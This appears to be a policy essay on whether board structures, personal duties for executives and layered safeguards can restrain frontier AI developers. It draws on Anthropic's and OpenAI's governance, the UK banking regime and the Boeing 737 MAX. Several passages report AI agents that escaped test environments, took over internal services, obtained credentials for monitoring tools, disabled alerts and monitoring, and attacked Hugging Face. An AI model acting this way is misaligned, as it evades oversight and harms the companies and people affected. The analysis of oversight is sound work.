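Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust because benefit-corporation status alone seemed too weak. The trust's five trustees have no financial interest in the company, and the trust holds a special share that lets it elect directors. Anthropic told investors that these directors would form a majority of the board.

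The trust's board majority depends on a seat that the founders can probably block. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's version of a news story, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three more in a vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee that the founders are likely to control has to consent. The blogger TheZvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also found complications with one of the trust's seats. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but exempts companies that a single holder controls.

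This matters most if the trust ever wants to replace Dario Amodei. It can't dismiss him directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would need a majority of the board. If three directors voted to remove him and three to keep him, the seventh would decide, and his sister would have had a say in choosing that person. An empty seat might also help him, because the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. A vote on his own job would presumably be a conflict, but a vote on whether to release a model might not. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's seats had been vacant since May.

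Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a supermajority of shareholders could do so, and that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the published terms were too vague to show how easily investors could use this power. It also notes that the company and some groups of shareholders could enforce the trust agreement. So although the trust exists to benefit the public, those who can take it to court have a financial interest in the company.

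According to TheZvi, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust. That may protect Anthropic if the trust goes astray, but it also limits what the trust can do if the founders are the problem.

The listing has left outside investors with little control. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters and that Anthropic has warned shareholders its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. An investor who complained about a delay for safety would therefore have a weak case. Anthropic can also afford a delay. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing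 raised more.

On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This sounds firmer than the filing, in which TheZvi found no plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Shareholders could sue if Amodei knowingly misled them, but a court would struggle to decide how long is "necessary".

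### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to become a more conventional business. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*. Under the agreed terms, the foundation appoints and can remove Group's directors.

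The terms also require those directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. This goes much further than ordinary benefit-corporation law. A director could not refuse the $200 million precaution just because it would cost shareholders more than it saved them. But the mission is vague. OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from it, leaving the aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity.

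The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation, not to Group. Its first chair under the agreement, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend Group's board meetings but may not be a Group director. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops its models and can order safety measures. The strongest measure the terms mention is halting a release, which the committee can do even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It is therefore debatable whether the committee had the power to stop July's tests, which mainly involved a model OpenAI did not plan to release.

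It is unclear whether the committee has ever overruled OpenAI's management. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an unused and untested power to stop is only a claim. When the restructuring took effect, every director of Group also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation could have used its power over directors only against its own members. The terms gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on Group's board.

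The attorneys general can enforce the arrangement because they supervise charities, but outsiders have had less success. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to undo OpenAI's conversion and lost in 2026 because he filed too late, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI files paperwork for IPO, capping wave of 3 mega debuts*. California's November suit relies on other laws, so the 2025 terms still seem untested in court.

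In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing but said it had not decided on the timing. Public shareholders would not choose its directors unless the structure changed. Before making any significant change to its governance, OpenAI would have to tell Delaware's attorney general, who could then object before the shares go on sale.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no court overturned their decision. Five days later OpenAI announced his return, and three of the four soon left the board.

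Staff and investors had forced the reversal. Microsoft, which had invested billions without getting a seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and their departure would have left the board in control of a company with few staff. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

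This is strong evidence that legal power over a chief executive can fail when the staff are loyal to him and can easily find work elsewhere. But the directors made mistakes that another board could avoid. They gave little explanation, had not won over the staff, and surprised the company's main investor. They did not accuse Altman of ignoring a specific danger, and employees might have reacted differently if the board had documented one.

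A narrower power, such as delaying a release, may work better. Few employees would resign over a month's delay, and even fewer if they had seen the test results, so OpenAI's safety committee has a better chance of holding back a model than the foundation has of removing a popular chief executive. Anthropic's trust would probably find it even harder to remove one, because the founders have stayed together since leaving OpenAI and could seek employees' votes as well as their support.

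### The White House accord's board committee

The accord of September 2026 commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to set up an independent board committee. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee must oversee the teams that run the company's safety controls, receive reports from them and from internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

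The clause sets no deadline and does not define "independent". Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee. KSL reported that its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, according to loops, though in Liddell's case this is an inference.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Mascellino reports, but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

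The committee could still affect suits under existing law. A board that has one is very unlikely to lose a claim that it set up no oversight system, even if the committee does little. But each auditor's report also gives named directors a warning, which shareholders may be able to see under Delaware's inspection rules. If the directors ignore the warning, they will find it much harder to claim that they did not know about the problem.

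## Would personal duties make senior managers more careful?

Boards meet only a few times a year, so executives make most of the decisions that could lead to an accident. In a large company, many people share each decision. An engineer builds a test environment for AI agents, a security team checks part of it, a manager sets the schedule, and a committee accepts everyone's assurances. If the agents escape, each person may honestly say that the part that failed was someone else's job.

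A fine on the company does little to make its senior managers more careful, because shareholders pay it. Suppose the EU fines a developer $600 million, and the executive who approved the release owns 0.01% of the shares. Her part of the fine is $60,000, and her bonus for releasing on time could easily be larger.

British banks had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or "hiding behind collective decision-making". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

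### How the British regime works

Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

1. A bank checks that a candidate for a top job is honest, competent and financially sound, and a regulator must then approve the appointment. The jobs include chief executive, head of operations and chair of the board's risk committee.
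2. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person answers for. The bank also keeps a map of who is responsible for what, which helps to expose gaps.
3. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control their part of the business and make it follow the rules. They may delegate work, but they have to supervise it.
4. A regulator can fine or ban a manager who fails to do this. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they did not.
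5. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

The criminal offence is narrow. Prosecutors must prove that the manager knew the decision might cause the bank to fail, and that their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. Nobody appears to have faced this charge in ten years. A similar offence for AI would need to be based on an event other than a bank's failure, and if that event were a catastrophe, the trial would come too late to prevent it.

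The regime also has a lower tier, under which banks must certify every year that other staff whose mistakes could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

### The fine on TSB's technology chief

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but online, telephone and branch services broke down. The failure affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully.

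The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. TSB had hired SABIS, a company in its group, to build and run the platform, and SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers. Abarca was responsible for the migration and for supervising SABIS, whose Spanish arm he used to run.

About two weeks before the move, Abarca asked SABIS for assurance that the platform was ready. SABIS replied that some tests were unfinished but that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. It also passed on its most important suppliers' promises, most of which came with caveats. Abarca then told TSB's board that he was satisfied it could rely on SABIS's confirmation. The board received a 972-page memo recommending the move, but its papers did not include SABIS's letter. In the memo, the heads of TSB's departments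 each stated that they were ready, and their statements were identical except for an extra paragraph about SABIS in Abarca's.

The PRA found that he should have asked for an updated confirmation, checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' promises critically, and reassessed SABIS when services that had moved earlier ran into problems. It did not blame him for failing to predict the breakdown, and it made no finding of dishonesty or recklessness. It also acknowledged that he had helped to postpone the migration in 2017.

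The regulator set the fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, and then cut it by 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, about a tenth of a year's income, and British rules forbid banks from paying such fines for their staff. TSB itself paid the two regulators £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

This standard would be useful in AI. Anthropic's models broke into real companies from test environments run by an outside evaluator. An executive with Abarca's duties could not simply have accepted the evaluator's word beforehand that its network was sealed.

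But the PRA took five years to impose the fine, and it investigated because the migration had gone wrong. If the platform had worked, probably nobody would have checked how carefully Abarca had read the letter.

### Has the regime changed how bankers behave?

Penalties are rare. From March 2016 to September 2020 the FCA opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The person fined was Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower. By April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*.

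The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) is much more positive. In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA urged caution about these results because it was asking firms it supervises about its own rules. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the financial institutions concerned.

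An independent survey of bank employees is somewhat better evidence. The share who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey had no comparison group, so other changes in banking could explain the rise. The PRA also found that firms had cut managers' bonuses after nearly 400 serious risk events between 2014 and 2018, but it could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more common.

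The best evidence that personal exposure matters comes from nineteenth-century New England. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran, 2021) studied banks there. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose if their bank failed. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But bankers in the study could have much of their household's wealth at risk, while Abarca lost about five weeks' pay.

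A small chance of punishment may do little to make senior managers more careful. Suppose an executive can earn an extra $100,000 by skipping a check and releasing a model a month early. Skipping it adds a 1% chance of a serious accident, and a regulator would punish her after one such accident in five, so her chance of a penalty is 0.2%. On average, a $200,000 fine would cost her $400, and losing $20 million in shares would cost her $40,000. Both amounts are less than the $100,000 she would gain, so she skips the check.

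Now suppose the regulator inspects the records of one release in four, and takes $1 million of the manager's pay if she skipped the check, whether or not anything went wrong. Skipping it then costs her $250,000 on average, so she does the check. Personal duties are therefore likely to work better if regulators enforce them before an accident.

The PRA already works partly in this way. It calls the regime "supervisory-led", and in its letters to banks it increasingly asks which senior manager is responsible for fixing a risk. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

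### Britain cuts the paperwork

The British government began consulting on reform in July 2025, and its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) set a target of halving the regulatory burden. The first changes took effect in April 2026. On 22 October the regulators proposed a second round that includes abolishing the certification tier.

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the regime covers about 139,000 people, and that the FCA expects annual compliance costs of £434.5 million to fall by about 53%. Firms could fill certain senior roles, including chair of the risk committee and head of internal audit, by notifying the regulator, without needing its approval first. Lawyers have warned that this could let in "bad apples", according to Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The loss of scrutiny may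 be modest, because by late 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate. However, firms withdrew 98 applications in a single year, and some of those withdrawals may have been refusals in effect.

According to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026), the regulators would also abolish the "other overall responsibility" function, which Abarca held. Firms would have to give its responsibilities to other senior managers. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) describes this change as applying only to firms that the FCA alone regulates, which would exclude banks.

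The changes depend partly on a bill before Parliament, and the regulators hope to bring in the new rules in the second half of 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The new rules would keep the duty to take reasonable steps and the requirement for firms to maintain statements of responsibilities. An AI version could start with these duties for perhaps ten executives at each developer and leave out the thousands of annual certificates.

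### Signatures, rats and cybersecurity

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports. Either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false report.

The evidence on certification is mixed. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found in 2007 that investors barely reacted when chief executives first certified their accounts, which suggests that investors learned little from the signatures. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting less but did more to raise reported profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research. The act changed many other rules too, so certification may not have caused this shift. An AI executive who had to certify test results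 might similarly be tempted to choose easier tests.

Prosecutors have also struggled to prove what executives knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health-care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the certification rules. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in its accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

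American food and drug law avoids this difficulty. Under the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, an executive who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be convicted of a minor crime even if he didn't know about the violation. He can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to subordinates, although an earlier warning about another warehouse had given him reason to doubt them.

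Courts have since gone further, sentencing two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not claim that they knew the eggs were contaminated. No good study seems to have measured whether the doctrine makes food safer. Jailing executives without proof that they knew of a danger is also hard to justify for AI, where even a careful executive may miss a model's dangerous ability.

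The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is closer to the British model. The management of a covered company must approve and oversee its security measures and take training, and can be liable if the company breaks these rules. For the most important companies, authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive as a last resort. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting the directive into national law, so it has little track record yet.

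### What exists or is proposed for AI

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code separates the managers who own a risk from those who monitor them, and requires oversight by a body such as a board committee, as well as internal or external assurance. Kodama and Chen note that signatories must also let staff challenge risk decisions openly and give risk managers incentives to estimate risk correctly. This allocation of responsibility is similar to a British responsibilities map, but any fine under the AI Act falls on the company. California's SB 53 likewise penalises the developer, not the manager who broke its plan.

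The AI Agent Accountability Act, the bill on hacking by AI agents, could go much further. Senator Chris Murphy said it would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time", MeriTalk reported. The strength of that threat depends on how prosecutors could link a missing safeguard to a particular executive. If they had to prove what a chief executive personally knew, he could defend himself as Scrushy did. A rule like the one in *Park* would make conviction much easier, but it could also punish someone who had been reasonably careful.

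Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a start that needs no new law. For each important decision, a developer would record:

- who supplied the evidence;
- who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said;
- who made the decision;
- whether anyone could still stop or reverse it;
- what happened afterwards.

The public would see a summary naming the person who decided, while an outside supervisor would see the whole record and keep the challengers' names confidential. The company would also say whether anyone had used or tested its power to stop, under independent observation. The number of stops is a poor measure of safety, because a high number may reflect either vigilance or bad work earlier on. The paper's preferred measure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

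Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The expiry date seems especially useful because an agent can keep running after the person who started it has moved to another job.

The paper supports its case with 50 older practices, from football referees to quarantine. These examples make the proposal easier to understand but, as the paper acknowledges, are not evidence that it would work at an AI company. The paper also discloses that three of its four writers work on tools for this kind of decision review.

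### One release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A regime based on the British one might divide responsibility as follows.

| Who signs? | What do they sign? | What would be a reasonable step? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of testing | The results, and a list of what remains untested | Repeating the main tests on the final version |
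| Head of security | The evidence that the safeguards work | Having people from outside the team try to break them |
| Executive in charge of the product | The decision to release | Answering the strongest objection in writing |
| Chief executive | Any decision to overrule a refusal | Giving reasons, and telling the board |

The executive in charge of the product should be responsible for the decision to release it because she can stop the release and gains the most if it goes ahead. Someone whose pay does not depend on the release should write the objection.

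It is hard to decide what is reasonable when experts disagree. Say one team estimates a 1% chance that the model would let criminals shut down a power grid, and another estimates 10%. The executive can't know who is right. A law should not punish her for guessing wrong, but it can require her to show both estimates to the board, find out why they differ, and decide in advance what evidence would make her withdraw the model. She might also release the model first to a small group of defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April.

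She should face no penalty if she does all this and criminals still attack the grid, but she should face one if she shows the board only the 1% estimate, even if nothing goes wrong. A regulator could make this standard clearer by publishing examples of good and bad decisions and updating them as tests improve.

The regime would also have to cover decisions made during testing. Under it, an executive responsible for OpenAI's tests would have had to sign off on restarting them in July. The signature alone would have changed nothing, but a reasonable step before signing would have been to ask whether anyone had seen similar traffic before. That question might have reached the team that had noticed the agents' messages in May.

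Requiring government approval of executives would be riskier in AI than in British banking. The Fable 5 shutdown makes it plausible that a government would refuse to approve the safety chief of a company it disliked. It would be safer for companies to notify the government of appointments, and for the government to be able to object if it publishes its reasons and allows a quick appeal.

### Scapegoats, paperwork and silence

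A company might give the responsibility to a junior safety manager and blame that person after an accident. The best protection is to hold people responsible only for decisions they have the power to stop, and to record those powers beforehand. This would not remove the problem entirely. Several committees and TSB's board were involved in the migration, but no other executive appears to have been fined. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person.

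Personal duties can also produce paperwork that mainly protects the people who sign it, as TSB's identical statements suggest. Managers may become too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. It helps if regulators judge how managers reached a decision instead of how it turned out, provided that they also accept a well-argued decision to release an AI system.

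The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Most firms told the PRA in 2020 that the regime had not stopped them from hiring the people they needed, but some reported difficulty recruiting from the technology sector. In the government's later consultation, several firms said that the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. This is a concern for AI developers, which compete for the same few experts, though a requirement that applied to every leading developer would give candidates fewer ways to avoid it. The requirement would also affect only the top jobs, so a researcher could still join without taking on personal liability.

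The hardest objection to answer is that personal duties could encourage concealment. Like a developer that fears lawsuits, an executive who could go to prison for ignoring a warning may prefer that nobody writes it down. Staley's attempt to unmask a whistleblower shows that even the head of a large bank, already under the regime, may target the person who raised a concern. Criminal penalties that depend on knowledge make this problem worse, because executives can avoid them by not finding out. A duty to take reasonable steps gives executives less reason to stay ignorant, since failing to ask can itself be a breach. Regulators could strengthen this duty by reducing the penalty for executives who report their own mistakes early, and by reserving the harshest penalties for those who hide evidence or punish the person who brought it to them.

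## Do the safeguards fail together?

None of the five safeguards is reliable on its own. A government may lack expertise, an auditor may want to keep a client, an employee may stay quiet, a court may act too late, and an executive may avoid finding out. Using several at once, which engineers call layered defence, makes sense if one tends to catch what another misses. It works much less well if the same event can disable every layer.

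The usual picture comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared an organisation's defences, such as training, to slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. The holes are weaknesses in each defence (NHS Wales' *Reason's Swiss Cheese Safety Model Toolkit*). If an error gets through one slice, another usually stops it, so harm results only when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people doing the work. Others, such as understaffing, come from how the system is designed or managed (RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*).

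*Understanding the "Swiss Cheese Model" and Its Application to Patient Safety* (Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, 2022) describes barriers at four levels, from front-line acts to senior management's decisions. The top level matters most here, because one bad decision there can weaken the barriers at every level below. Critics find the model too simple and static, according to *Hot cheese*. That criticism is fair when the model is applied to AI safeguards, which change over time and affect one another.

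### What one shared cause does to the odds

Suppose that each of five safeguards misses 20% of dangers, and that a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The share of dangers that gets past all five is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032%

or about one in 3,100. Now add a 5% chance that a single cause defeats all five, for instance because the developer hides the danger from everyone. The share becomes

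5% + 95% × 0.032% = 5.03%

or about one in 20. Anyone who studied the safeguards one at a time would barely notice the change, since each would now miss 24% of dangers instead of 20%.

A sixth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the share of dangers that get past every safeguard only from 5.03% to 5.01%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 2.5%. Making one of the five safeguards immune to the shared cause would lower it to about 1%, if that safeguard still missed 20% of dangers.

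The calculation overstates the protection in one respect, because it assumes that each safeguard can stop a danger by itself. An employee's report stops nothing unless somebody acts on it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) treats this gap between finding a risk and acting on it as one of the two main problems in the field. If employees report 80% of dangers and a regulator acts on 80% of the reports, together they stop 64% of dangers. Two safeguards that each independently stopped 80% would together stop 96%.

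### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. All the safeguards were present in some form. The 737 MAX had needed government approval, foreign regulators had reviewed it, employees had raised concerns, Boeing was liable for accidents, and its directors had a duty of oversight.

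The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

This delegated inspection was probably the first safeguard to fail. A House committee reported in 2020 that when MCAS activated wrongly in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond in four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because calling it a new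 function might mean more certification work and pilot training.

Pilot training mattered to Boeing because it was competing with a new Airbus model. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions to fly the MAX. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. Foreign regulators relied heavily on the FAA's work, so they were a much weaker second check than they appeared.

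Employees' warnings did not change the outcome either. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes, but they refused. Ethiopian investigators later linked the second crash to a production fault, though American investigators disputed this.

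After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, trusting pilots to cope and Boeing to finish in time. It already knew about the danger, so missing information was no longer the main problem.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest went to airlines. Prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. Two days before the three years ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected that deal in December, partly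 because of its process for choosing an outside monitor. In 2025 the department settled for about $1.1 billion with no guilty plea and no independent monitor. The same judge dismissed the charge that November, although he did not think this was in the public interest.

Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021 because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

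Mark Forkner, the MAX's former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding the 2016 change from the FAA. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, left with about $62 million in shares and pension and later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors.

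Several of these failures shared a cause. The FAA's training officials, foreign regulators, airlines and Boeing's own board all depended on what Boeing's staff told them, and the staff had a reason to tell them less because Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. Knowledge was also scattered within the company, which probably made it harder to convict anyone. Liability failed for a different reason. Boeing could afford to pay, and by most estimates the crashes cost it more than $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training. But the threat of such costs does little if the people in charge don't believe a crash is likely.

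The case shows that five safeguards can fail on one product, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. Much the same system usually works very well. Between the crash of a regional airliner in February 2009 and a collision over Washington in January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person.

### Shared causes in AI

Outsiders who check frontier developers depend on them for information even more than the FAA depended on Boeing. OpenAI chose which week METR and Redwood Research would examine, and California says the company has left its detailed questions unanswered (Los Angeles Times). Even an honest developer might not have accurate information to give. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained access to 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for its own security-monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks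 before Hugging Face breach* (2026). According to California's complaint, OpenAI also reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press). If agents can do that, auditors, directors and courts may all rely on the same incomplete logs.

Competition puts pressure on the people who check developers as well as on the developers. A government may hesitate to restrict domestic companies in case foreign ones pull ahead, and an employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if a rival overtakes it. California's Attorney General blames the July attack on a culture that puts growth before safety. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and there is no sign in OpenAI's published account that competition influenced the decisions to let the tests continue.

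Rivals are also less independent than they look, because they make similar mistakes. Anthropic's and Meta's models got out of their test environments too, so an engineer from either company who had visited OpenAI in June might have thought its test environment was normal.

There are few outside evaluators, so developers and governments keep turning to the same ones, and a blind spot in one group's methods can affect several companies. Mehta proposes to measure outside testing in a way that takes account of this. Each hour of testing counts for less if the tester is less independent or has less access:

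counted hours = hours × independence × access

Mehta gives full access to a model's internals a weight of 1 and ordinary outside access a weight of 0.2. If a fully independent team spent 1,000 hours testing with ordinary access, those hours would count as only 200. Mehta would also discount hours that different evaluators spend on the same weaknesses. The weights are placeholders, but the method would at least stop a developer from presenting ten similar outside tests as ten separate checks.

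Evaluators could become more alike if they rely on AI in their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. OpenAI already uses its own models to search its systems for vulnerabilities. If a regulator and an auditor used the same model to read a developer's logs, both might miss the same thing.

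Governments depend on the companies they would have to restrain. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. This money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which is good evidence that financial dependence does not always stop a government from acting. Other states depend less on the industry, and Alabama had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August. But in September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois, the three states with disclosure laws for frontier developers, asked the companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). At the federal level, Mehta notes that neither the Commerce Department's export control bureau nor its testing centre,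 CAISI, has a mandate to require incident reports.

Finally, a developer can avoid several safeguards at once by keeping a model inside the company or by developing it in another country. The evidence is much stronger for keeping models internal. Mehta describes internal systems as among the least governed, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal system. Moving abroad would be slow and expensive for a company with American data centres and staff. The more likely problem is that a foreign developer, beyond the reach of American inspectors, whistleblower laws and perhaps courts, builds an equally dangerous model.

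Isolation can also give a false sense of security. Mehta would score the damage a model could do by multiplying its computing power, autonomy and reach into other systems. A perfectly isolated model would score zero, however capable it was, because it would have no reach. He therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models, which is sensible given how often isolation failed this summer.

### How safeguards help and hinder one another

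Safeguards can make one another much more effective. An employee who remembers the date of an odd alert can show an inspector where to look among millions of test records. When the California Attorney General's office sued OpenAI, it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. An audit report can give a court evidence that the developer knew about a problem. A named executive gives employees someone to write to before an inspection or lawsuit is necessary. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May might have raised the alarm more effectively if everyone had known whose job it was to stop a test.

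The safeguards can also weaken one another. A safe harbour gives developers a reason to accept audits, but it weakens the threat of a lawsuit. That threat, however, discourages developers from keeping candid records. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, admits that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Less than 12 weeks later, California alleged in court that the company had ignored or missed such signs (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state would probably have obtained the facts anyway, but lawyers may well advise the next developer to publish less about an incident.

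Government approval can protect a company from lawsuits by people its product harms. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that a patient injured by a burst heart catheter could not sue under state law over its design and label, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved both. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug's approved label. The rulings differed because the statute on medical devices overrides state requirements that differ from federal ones, while the statute on drugs has no such clause. If Congress creates a licence for frontier models, it can avoid this conflict between licensing and liability by stating that approval does not bar lawsuits.

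### The Hugging Face incident, safeguard by safeguard

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the danger before the attack. One team noticed warning signs in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, but the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board that on-call staff had already identified. The tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

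No law required OpenAI to report any of this to a government. The table shows when a report would have been due if the law had covered any loss of control, even a harmless one, as Arnold and Llerena propose.

| What OpenAI noticed | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| The alert of 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
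| The compromised service, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

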